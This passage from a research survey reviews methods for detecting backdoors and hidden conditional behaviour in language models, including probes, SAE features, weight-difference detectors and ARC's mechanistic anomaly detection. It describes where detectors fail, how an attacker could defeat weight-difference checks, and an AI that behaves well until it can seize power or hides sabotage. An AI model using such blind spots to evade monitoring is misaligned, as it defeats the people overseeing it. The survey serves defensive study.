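|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The classifier still does better on four of the six models, but the transferred probe does slightly better on the other two, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though it was trained only on yes-or-no questions. None of these detectors would work well as an alarm by itself.

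The probe scores are far below Anthropic's 0.99, but the tests differ too much for this to count as a failed replication. A question about danger is clearly related to insecure code, but much less so to misjudging the sentiment of a film review. Anthropic's untriggered prompts were also harmless, whereas in the jailbreak test Mahmoud and colleagues used harmful requests with the trigger removed. Both groups therefore contained dangerous requests, and a probe that responds to danger in the request would score both highly. Finally, Mahmoud and colleagues planted these backdoors with a single pass of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If lighter training produces a less prominent switch, Anthropic's explanation predicts a weaker probe.

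These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. On the jailbreak backdoor, one of the closest to Anthropic's idea of defection, probes fitted on the backdoored model itself scored between 0.54 and 0.84. This is good evidence that near-perfect detection does not extend to backdoors in general, though it gives no reason to doubt Anthropic's measurements on its own models.

#### Scores below chance

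An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the detector ranks prompts the wrong way round, and it can reflect a strong signal. On the password-locked Llama model, the probe scored 0.106, so a triggered prompt outscored an untriggered one only about 11% of the time. Reversing the sign of the probe would give 0.894. With 100 prompts in each group, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard error of

√((100 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 100 × 100)) ≈ 0.04,

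so 0.106 is almost ten standard errors from chance. A reversal makes sense for this backdoor, because the password stops the misbehaviour.

Reversing every score would not fix the averages, however. On Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 0.849 for the refusal backdoor and 0.160 for the country backdoor. It carries information about both, but its output tends to be high for the first trigger and low for the second, and an investigator without triggered prompts could not tell which to look for. The average for this model, 0.60, looks like a weak signal because it combines fairly strong signals that point in opposite directions. Mahmoud and colleagues also define their direction as pointing from misbehaving answers to aligned ones, the opposite of Anthropic's. Even if they forgot to allow for this, a single sign error could not make the two triggers shift the probe's output in opposite directions.

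#### The best single feature

Mahmoud and colleagues report their highest averages, 0.70 to 0.87, for the "best" SAE feature, but do not say how they chose it. If they tried many features on the labelled test prompts and kept the highest scorer, some of the score is luck, as with the best of Anthropic's random directions. With a standard error of 0.04, the best of ten useless features would score about 0.56 on average, and the best of 65,000, the number in the Qwen3-8B dictionary, about 0.68. The best features score well above that in most cases, so they probably carry a signal. But an investigator without triggered prompts could not select a feature by its test score.

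### Whether different backdoors share features

A detector can transfer from one backdoor to another only if the two have something in common inside the model. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors pass through the same small set of features. For each backdoor, they ran the original and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts and computed the average shift of each SAE feature,

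Δ_i = average over triggered prompts of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the original model),

where z_i is the activation of feature i. They listed the ten features with the largest shifts for each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B (jailbreak, password-locking and "WE ARE WATCHING YOU"). Five features appeared on at least two lists.

Random lists of ten features from a dictionary of 65,000 would almost never share a feature. But the comparison is with a model that had no fine-tuning, so features that shift in any fine-tuning could appear on every list. A harmless fine-tune with the same settings would show whether they do. Antoun and colleagues found that the French and German triggers in Gaperon-8B share features, but they did not test a fake Latin trigger, which leaves a similar gap.

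#### Steering and ablation

The next step was to add or subtract each of the five features and see whether the behaviour changed. Subtracting one reduced the success rate by 96% for the sentiment backdoor, 79% for the country backdoor and 44% for the refusal backdoor, none of which had been used to choose the features. Another feature eliminated the refusals and reduced unsafe country advice by 81%, but had no effect on sentiment. No single feature suppressed every backdoor, so this looks more like partial overlap between the backdoors than a common switch.

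Adding features to untriggered prompts gave less consistent results. One feature produced unsafe country advice on 78% of prompts but refusals on only 1%. Each of the five features flipped the sentiment label on 65% to 91% of prompts, but the label may be easy to flip. Adding the defection probe's direction flipped it every time, yet subtracting that direction removed only 4% of the triggered sentiment errors. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report steering with random features, which would show how much any addition of this size disturbs the model.

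A stronger test blocked the shared features while the model was learning a backdoor. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate after training was 3% instead of 95% for the jailbreak and 2% instead of 89% for the country backdoor. General knowledge scores changed little in the models where they were measured, so the intervention had not just stopped those models from working. It helped much less in some other cases. For the country backdoor on Gemma-3-4B, the success rate was 29% instead of 32%.

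The features were less related to a backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues planted by editing the weights directly. The most effective feature reduced the backdoor's success rate by 42%, the others by at most 22%, and all the detectors they tested on it scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The other backdoors all came from LoRA training with the same settings, so some of what they share may come from the training procedure rather than from being backdoors.

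#### Trigger-activated changes

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared backdoors without using SAEs. For a trigger t, they define the trigger-activated change at layer l as

TAC_l(t) = average over prompts x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)].

Subtracting a prompt's activation without the trigger from its activation with the trigger removes much of what is specific to the prompt. Researchers trained pairs of jailbreak backdoors into the same model and computed the cosine similarity between the activation changes that the two triggers caused at the last token. The triggers included an inserted word, a random string, Biblical and Shakespearean style, and particular sentence structures. From the middle layers onwards, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

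The similarity may reflect only that both triggers turn a refusal into compliance. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues looked for prompts on which the two triggers led to clearly different answers. They found only 4 among 99, and similarity stayed high on those. But in the example they give, both answers comply with the same harmful request, one with a description and the other with code, so the switch from refusal to compliance is still there.

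Their other control is more informative. They optimised a suffix that makes the model comply without either backdoor, and kept the 16 prompts on which the suffix and both backdoors led to nearly the same answer. The two backdoors' effects on the activations were more similar to each other than either was to the suffix's effect. Compliance alone therefore doesn't account for the similarity, at least for this pair of triggers on these 16 prompts.

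Iwahana and colleagues then used the similarity to remove an unknown backdoor. They planted a second backdoor with their own trigger, "BadMagic", and trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the success rate of the unknown random-string trigger from 84% of requests to 1%. Training the model to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger reduced it only to 58%.

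This may be partly because backdoors respond to approximations of their triggers. Before the researchers planted "BadMagic", the model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33% of harmful requests containing that word, compared with 5% of those without any trigger. It had apparently learned to respond to odd insertions more generally.

Sharing was much weaker between different behaviours. When the researchers' own backdoor made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected a jailbreak backdoor. This is evidence against a switch common to all backdoors. However, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found overlap between some different behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each triggered by three unusual words, and then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. Removing the backdoor that switches to German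 also suppressed the one that switches to French, as did removing either backdoor that changes capitalisation. Removing the backdoor that writes "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French one. Further training on ordinary text had no such effects.

All this work is a reason to choose a practice backdoor that resembles the suspected one. An investigator worried about a jailbreak backdoor can plant one, collect triggered prompts for it and fit a detector, with some hope that the detector will transfer to the suspected backdoor. There is much less reason to expect it to catch backdoors involving insecure code or a fixed phrase. Iwahana and colleagues tested only removal, though, and did not measure how well a detector built this way would work.

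### Detectors built from weight changes

Someone who has the model from which a suspect was fine-tuned can look directly at what the fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan do this without any examples of bad behaviour. Consider a weight matrix W that turns an input activation a into Wa. One step of gradient descent on one example changes it by

−η g aᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. This change affects the output only along the direction g. If many poisoned examples have similar a and g, their changes add up in the same direction.

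To find such directions, Zhong and Raghunathan apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the total change,

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

Each v_i is an input direction, u_i the corresponding output direction, and σ_i the strength of the change. The method uses the two matrices through which each layer's attention heads and MLP write to the residual stream, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each. It excludes the last three layers for numerical reasons, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model.

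They then run the model on ordinary conversations, compute the cosine between every token's activation and each direction u_i, and record the lowest and highest values for each direction. A prompt is flagged if any token's cosine falls outside the range for that direction by more than a small margin. Both ends of the range must be checked because the sign of u_i is arbitrary, since reversing u_i and v_i together leaves their product unchanged. Checking both ends also avoids the problem with the defection probes that ranked triggered prompts lowest.

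The false positive rate has a simple bound. Suppose the investigator has seen n − 1 ordinary prompts and receives another of the same kind. For any one direction, each of the n prompts is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n. The same is true of the lowest value. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore at most

2t / n.

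The bound is about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan measured lower rates, 0.2% to 0.7%, probably because one unusual prompt tends to set several records and because the margin lowers the rate further. The bound assumes that the new prompt comes from the same kind of traffic as the earlier ones.

#### Detection rates

In eight of the nine combinations of trigger and training method tested, the detector flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, counting the model's reply as well as the prompt. The triggers included single words and pairs of words that both had to be present, and the training methods included LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback. In the runs with single-word triggers and full fine-tuning, the detector flagged every triggered prompt at a checkpoint well before the backdoor had fully formed, when the trigger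 did not yet always produce the behaviour.

In the ninth case, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, the detector flagged only 67% of conversations, or 27% when it saw the prompt alone. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already covered them. But common words explain at most part of the result, because after they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the detector still flagged only 70% of conversations, although it caught 53% from the prompt alone.

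The method also partly worked when the condition was a topic instead of a string. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" certain material. The detector flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in the third.

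Mahmoud and colleagues report much weaker results for a baseline that also uses SVD, with an average AUROC between 0.25 and 0.63. But they used a single direction from another backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan use more than a thousand directions from the model they are monitoring, and check every token both ways along each one.

The low scores are also partly due to the arbitrary sign of the baseline's direction. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the baseline scored 0.275 and 0.251 on the jailbreak backdoor, from which the direction was derived. An investigator with labelled jailbreak prompts would have reversed the direction, raising the averages from 0.37 and 0.31 to 0.63 and 0.69. Reversing it for the password-locked Gemma-3-12B would raise the score from 0.048 to 0.952. The baseline's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well Zhong and Raghunathan's detector would perform on these models.

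#### Dependence on the base model and the traffic

Keeping the directions separate makes detection more reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan measured only the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations, they caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but 12% in another, at a false positive rate of about 2%. Safety training had also changed the activations on harmful requests, in some models more than the backdoor had. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for two models but no better than chance for another.

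The ordinary traffic must not contain the trigger, or the trigger's activations become part of the normal range. The published algorithm also expands the range after each alarm, so later prompts with the same trigger may go undetected. An operator who wants to catch every use of a trigger would have to keep flagged prompts out of the range. An attacker can also interfere, for example by reordering the model's internal dimensions so that subtracting the base model's weights gives a meaningless result. Zhong and Raghunathan say that the resulting weight difference would be large enough to expose the reordering, but they don't claim that their method resists attackers who know about it.

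Weight changes can also help determine whether a model contains a backdoor at all. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a scan that flags unusual adapters, the sets of weights that LoRA adds to a model, based on how concentrated their singular values are. The scan never runs the model, so it can screen many downloads with little compute, but it doesn't identify triggered prompts.

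### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

Anthropic's objection to its own result also applies to the later detectors, because researchers tested nearly all of them on planted backdoors. Some of these experiments suggest that detection depends on how the backdoor was planted. For an earlier version of their work, Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned models on a small public dataset of uneven quality, which left the models partly incoherent. Their detector flagged 99% of triggered conversations for single-word triggers, 73% for models with several alternative triggers and 56% for triggers that required two strings. With a cleaner dataset, the same method flagged 100%, 93% and 100%. A condition that a model learns from ordinary text might well resemble the backdoors trained on the uneven dataset more than those trained on the cleaner one.

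Mahmoud and colleagues tested one behaviour that was only partly planted. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. A model trained this way answers "Mossad" when asked on a date in 2027 to name the world's best intelligence agency. The researchers chose the association with the year, but the model extended it to questions unlike those in its training data.

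Their five shared features did not respond strongly in this model, and steering with them did not reliably suppress the behaviour. Only two features consistently suppressed it, and both concerned Hebrew text and Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that such a model has learned a local association between concepts rather than a general switch into another mode. This is only one model and one association, but it is the kind of case where Anthropic's concern implies a detector would fail. A detector trained to recognise a switch into misbehaviour could miss a model whose answers change because one subject has become more prominent.

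Weight differences may be more useful here, since using them doesn't require knowing in advance what misbehaviour looks like. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to ordinary instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They ran a million conversations through each model and had another language model describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. They then tested the models on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

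They also found directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, in all three models. OLMo's training data is public, and only about 0.1% of the examples they sampled from it were about Midjourney. Politics made up 2% to 4% of the sample, but none of the descriptions mentioned it. How often a topic appears in training therefore doesn't determine whether it leaves a visible direction.

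These behaviours arose in ordinary fine-tuning, so they are better evidence about unplanted conditions than another artificial trigger would be. But they are harmless and easy to observe, and the conversations contained plenty of examples. A hidden condition that never occurred in the million conversations would not produce an extreme value, so it would not appear in the descriptions. There is also no complete list of what these models learned, so the share of their conditional behaviours that the method found is unknown.

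Anthropic proposed looking for training environments in which models become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, and safely creating such models in the laboratory. Testing a probe on them would be harder than testing it on a sleeper agent, because researchers would have to work out when the model misbehaves before they could label the test prompts or measure the probe's recall.

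## Flagging outputs produced by unusual internal computation

Most of the detectors in the previous section depend on some idea of what misbehaviour looks like, drawn from either questions about danger or a practice backdoor. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from good behaviour instead. The investigator works out how a network normally produces a certain kind of output, then flags any new output of that kind that the network produced differently. In principle, this could catch a triggered reply when nobody knows the trigger or the behaviour, and could also catch conditional behaviour that nobody planted.

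Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI alignment group, proposed the idea in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has computed internally when its users cannot check the answer.

### The diamond in the vault

A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the model can predict a picture of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The picture looks the same in each case, so the owner can't tell from it whether the diamond is safe.

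Christiano's proposal starts with a set of trusted situations in which nobody interfered with the cameras. In these situations, the model regularly predicts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond from several angles at once, in frame after frame. The investigator looks for an explanation of why these weights produce that pattern on these inputs. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement and the cameras record light reflecting off them. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, the investigator checks whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction.

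Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same only because the thief matched the fake to the original. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. The normal explanation is that small disturbances leave the atoms where they are, but here a very large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

In general terms, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how clearly it predicts a diamond, and let E[f] be its average on trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the investigator wants to know how much of the difference

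f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on trusted inputs, and how much comes from something new. Backdoors fit this description well, because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms for producing an output. ARC recommends them as a test case for that reason, and the next section takes up a stricter version in which the defender must choose a method before the attacker plants anything.

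### Unusual inputs and unusual computation

Ordinary anomaly detection measures the object itself. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano, gave the example of a factory that might reject any widget several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Applied to a language model, the same approach flags strange prompts.

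An ordinary prompt can lead to unusual computation. For example, "Current year: 2024" is ordinary text, but it changes what the sleeper agents compute. A model can also process an unusual prompt in the usual way. If it has learned to add, it may use the same method on two numbers larger than any in its training data, and Xu would not want to flag that output.

The explanation also doesn't have to make sense to humans. Suppose interpretability researchers map a network using only trusted inputs, and leave out the parts that don't affect the output on those inputs. If someone tampers with the cameras, one of the omitted parts starts to affect the output, and the values of the mapped parts no longer follow from one another. The researchers can detect this without knowing what any part represents, because they only need a list of the parts and a rule for how each depends on the others.

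Some researchers therefore treat mechanistic anomaly detection as interpretability without the labels. They take a network and a set of trusted inputs and try any description of normal computation that they can fit, such as an unlabelled circuit or the statistics of the activations. They then test empirically how well it finds anomalies. ARC more ambitiously wants a formal definition of an explanation and a method that works even in the worst case, but it had no adequate definition when it published the proposal.

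The two-word neuron from the first section shows how an explanation can expose a trigger that never appeared in the trusted data. Any explanation of why the model writes secure code on trusted prompts has to include the fact that h is zero, so the explanation fails as soon as both words appear. Xu made the same argument when Filan asked about an AI that checks the date and behaves well until day 50. If training stops at day 40, the check gives the same result throughout training, and the good behaviour depends on that result. On day 50 the result changes, which is enough to raise an alarm before anyone knows what the AI will do next.

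### Which mechanisms count as normal

A real network may have many ways of producing the same output, and the trusted data may contain a few bad cases that nobody noticed. ARC sketches a cautious rule for this. Suppose N separate mechanisms make the diamond appear on camera, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and the investigator is confident that the bad ones have a total probability below ε. A set S of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if

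Σ p_k over k in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

For a new input, the investigator finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the output. If that set leaves most of the output unexplained, the input is suspicious.

For example, suppose that in 90% of the trusted cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 9.5% the defences stopped a thief, and in 0.5% someone had secretly tampered with the cameras. Let ε be 1%. The first two mechanisms together cover 99.5% of cases, so they are plausibly good even without the tampering mechanism. They do not explain a new case of tampering, so the rule flags it. The rule does not flag a new case in which the defences stop a thief, because any set that leaves out this mechanism covers at most 90.5% of cases and is not plausibly good.

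If thefts were rarer, the shares might be 99.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%. A set without successful defences would still cover 99.7% of cases, so it would be plausibly good, and the rule would flag a successful defence just as it flags tampering. ARC calls this the more severe kind of false alarm. A model that has never seen a robbery may know how to stop one, but the rule would still flag its solution.

Xu distinguishes the case where new inputs come from the same source as n trusted ones from the case where the world has changed. In the first case, flagging everything new produces false alarms at a rate of about 1/n, which the investigator can reduce by collecting more data. Zhong and Raghunathan's bound on false alarms uses the same kind of counting. The second case is harder. For example, a model trained in 2023 will eventually see the year 2024 for the first time, and the rule that catches the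 day-50 check would also flag this harmless change.

#### Two sensors and a common cause

The owner wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but does not mind if it is still in the vault for a new reason. To distinguish these cases, ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases and each sensor is positive half the time, both sensors are positive in 50% of cases, because the diamond causes both readings. If the sensors were independent, both would be positive in only 25%.

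Any good explanation of the trusted data has to include the diamond's presence as the common cause of both sensor readings, but it can leave out the very rare case in which both sensors fail at once by chance. Both readings still depend on the diamond being there after a novel defence, whereas after tampering each has its own cause. The sign of tampering is therefore that the investigator can explain each reading separately without explaining why they agree.

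A later version of the idea relies on tampering being fragile. If someone undoes half the actions in a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. If they undo half the actions in a plan that really protects the diamond, the thief may escape with it, but the cameras will still agree.

A former ARC researcher has raised several problems with this. If the thief also attacks the cameras, undoing half of an honest defence leaves some cameras protected and others not, so an honest plan looks like tampering. If the model pays somebody else to tamper, removing some of its actions may stop the whole scheme or none of it, so the pictures stay consistent with each other. A plan with k actions also has 2ᵏ subsets to check. The researcher expects false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a thief brings an unfamiliar kind of drill, while others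 at ARC expect them only in more outlandish situations, and nobody can settle this without a working algorithm.

The choice of explanation also matters for an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. If the explanation is just that the AI acts to gain power in the long run, it also covers the betrayal, which would then count as normal. A more detailed explanation would include the AI's belief that it cannot yet succeed, and would fail when that belief changed. But more detailed explanations also fail more often for harmless reasons. The trusted data might also contain small acts of sabotage that nobody caught, in which case the explanation of normal behavior would include sabotage.

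### Measuring distance from normal activations

To test the idea today, researchers need a cruder description of normal computation. Earlier work on image classifiers produced some. Activation clustering divides the activations for each class of training images into two groups and checks whether one looks poisoned. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which a class's activations vary most and removes the images that lie furthest out along it. Both methods are mainly for cleaning training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard choice for checking new inputs against a trusted set.

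1. Choose a layer and a token position, usually the last. Run the model on n trusted inputs and store the activation vectors h₁, …, h_n.
2. Compute their mean and covariance matrix,

   μ = (1/n) Σ h_i,

   C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (h_i − μ)(h_i − μ)ᵀ.

3. Give each new activation h the score

   D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)).

4. Score some trusted inputs that played no part in step 2 and set the threshold at, say, their 99th percentile. About 1% of similar inputs will then raise a false alarm.
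5. Flag every new input that scores above the threshold.

With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from its mean. With several, the inverse covariance matrix adjusts for how the activations normally vary together.

Suppose there are two activations, x and y, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on trusted inputs, and a correlation of 0.9. Then

D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

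If the activations follow a normal distribution, a trusted input scores above D with probability exp(−D²/2), so the threshold for 1% false alarms is about 3.03.

| New input | x | y | D | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual combination | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Unusual combination | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6.7 | Yes |

About 13% of values lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so a detector that checked x and y separately would pass both inputs. In the vault example, x might measure how much the predicted picture looks like a diamond, and y how strongly the model represents a diamond in the room. The two rise and fall together on trusted inputs, but after tampering x can be high while y is low.

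In the example, both points are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the first has moved in a direction in which trusted activations vary a lot. The method may miss a trigger that pushes activations in that direction.

For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix C has no inverse unless it is estimated from more than 4,096 trusted inputs. With fewer inputs, investigators can add a small constant to C's diagonal or keep only the directions with the most variance. Keeping only those directions can discard useful information. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the distance computed from only the top principal components had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the full distance.

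A mean and a covariance matrix describe which activations normally occur together, but not why they do. The method is therefore closer to ordinary anomaly detection on the network's activations than to Christiano's proposal. An unfamiliar topic can raise the anomaly score just as a hidden mechanism can.

### The quirky language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this method and many others on what it calls quirky language models. These models answer as well as they can when the prompt mentions a character called Alice, but when it mentions Bob, they follow a consistent rule of thumb that is only sometimes right. A detector that has seen only Alice's prompts has to recognise when the model is answering as it does for Bob.

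In the first version of the test, from December 2023, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts were hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones. With Mahalanobis scoring on Mistral 7B, the change made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

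They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task, then compared several kinds of internal features:

- activations, mostly from the residual stream;
- attribution features, which estimate how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No";
- probe features, which estimate how much the same kind of replacement would disturb a probe trained to predict the model's answer;
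- SAE features, and activations transformed by a normalising flow, a network that maps a complicated distribution onto a simpler one.

Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a new point with the density around its nearest trusted neighbours. For SAEs, they also counted the features that fired on a new input but never on a trusted one. All these detectors are "online", meaning they judge one input at a time using only trusted data. The following table gives their AUROCs by task.

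| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
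| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detection was good on arithmetic in both models and mixed elsewhere, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. The "best" columns overstate the methods' performance, because choosing the best detector for a task requires labelled examples of Bob's behaviour. On natural language inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 with attribution features but only 0.51 with activations. On city populations, activations did better, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.91 for attribution.

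Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour on natural language inference, SciQ or hemispheres, so there was little to detect, and the low scores on these tasks are not real failures. Without these three tasks, the average score for Llama rises from 0.71 to 0.80. The detectors failed more clearly on city populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob but most detectors still performed close to chance.

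Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. Most detectors did about as well on these as on the others. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 where the answers agreed and 0.79 where they differed. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to catch cases like these, where the output is the same and only the reason for it differs. But a detector that had only learned to tell Alice-like names from Bob-like ones would produce the same result.

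#### Looking at a whole batch

The researchers also tried offline detectors, which use the whole unlabelled test set before scoring it. The best was quantum entropy scoring, which averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This method rescales the activations so that trusted inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, then searches for a direction in which the test inputs vary much more. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction.

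Suppose a share q of the test inputs is anomalous and lies Δ units from the rest along some direction. The variance there is about

1 + q(1 − q)Δ².

If half of the inputs are anomalous and Δ is 3, the variance is 3.25 and the direction stands out. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, the variance is 1.009, and sampling noise could easily hide the difference. Bob's prompts were not rare in the test data, and they shared a single odd way of answering. A trigger that appears once in a million prompts would add almost no variance for this method to detect.

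#### Reasons for the uneven results

Nearly all the activation-based detectors measured the same thing. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the SAE feature count. The correlation with attribution features was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not help. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that look only at activations.

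EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces most of the difference between tasks to how far apart the two modes lie in activation space. With μ_A and μ_B for the average activations on Alice's and Bob's test prompts and C_AB for their joint covariance, it measures

separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(C_AB),

where the trace Tr adds up the variances in all directions. According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. The finding explains the results but doesn't help anyone predict them, because the ratio requires labelled examples from Bob. The variance of the output logits, which needs no such labels, explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

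Llama was also less confident than Mistral and tended to give Alice's answers even on Bob's prompts. But EleutherAI stresses that Llama was still clearly quirky on some of the tasks where detection failed. A model's behavior can therefore change in a way that matters while its activations stay within the normal range.

Detection failed on SciQ for a different reason. Over 99% of the easy questions had "true" as the correct answer, while over 99% of the hard ones had "false", so an ordinary hard question looked abnormal whoever was asking. This imbalance was an accident, but it shows how a harmless change in traffic can hide the change an investigator is looking for. Such an imbalance does not always prevent detection, which was nearly perfect on Mistral for the population task despite a similar imbalance.

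After these results, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority. The evidence comes from two fairly small models, and Bob's rules are simple and artificial. ARC had also suggested more natural tests. In one, characters in the trusted examples scream because the model treats them as frightened, and the detector must notice when a character screams because the model treats her as excited. Success on such tests would be better evidence that a detector can distinguish reasons in general.

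### Comparison with a distilled model

If investigators have a smaller model that they trust, they might use it as the description of normal behaviour. They could train a model m to imitate the original model M on trusted inputs, run both on each new input, and accept M's answer only if

d(M(x), m(x)) < τ,

where d measures the difference between two answers and τ is a threshold. One objection is that m makes the detector unnecessary. Using m directly is cheaper than running both models, and m always gives an answer, whereas the detector sometimes withholds one.

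The objection works against this detector, though M's answer may still be somewhat better than m's when the two are close. It is weaker against detectors that examine the reasons for an answer. M may give a better answer than m by applying its normal mechanisms more skilfully, and a detector of unusual mechanisms could accept that answer even if it is far from m's. Comparing outputs can also miss a problem when the models agree, as when both correctly predict what a fake diamond will look like on camera.

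Comparing the models' activations instead of their answers avoids part of this problem. Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching does this, and it does not require the clean model to be good enough to replace the suspect model.

ARC has studied a related case in which the trusted model is good but too slow for regular use. The task is to detect, without running the slow model, when a faster, untrusted model gives a different answer. This gives "anomaly" a precise meaning, but the former ARC researcher sees no way to use the slow model's workings to detect one. In chess, for example, the slow model might be an exhaustive search of all possible games and the fast one a neural network that plays well without such a search. To explain why they usually agree, an investigator would have to match parts of the network to parts of the search, and there may be no such match.

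### ARC's work in 2026

In 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research time on turning explanations into an anomaly detector. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift towards the narrower goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. One can estimate a network's average output, for instance, by running it on many random inputs, or by using the weights to track how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. ARC has an algorithm of the second type that is more efficient than sampling for a simple kind of network with random weights.

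*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". The researcher still thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. But nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. The researcher cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

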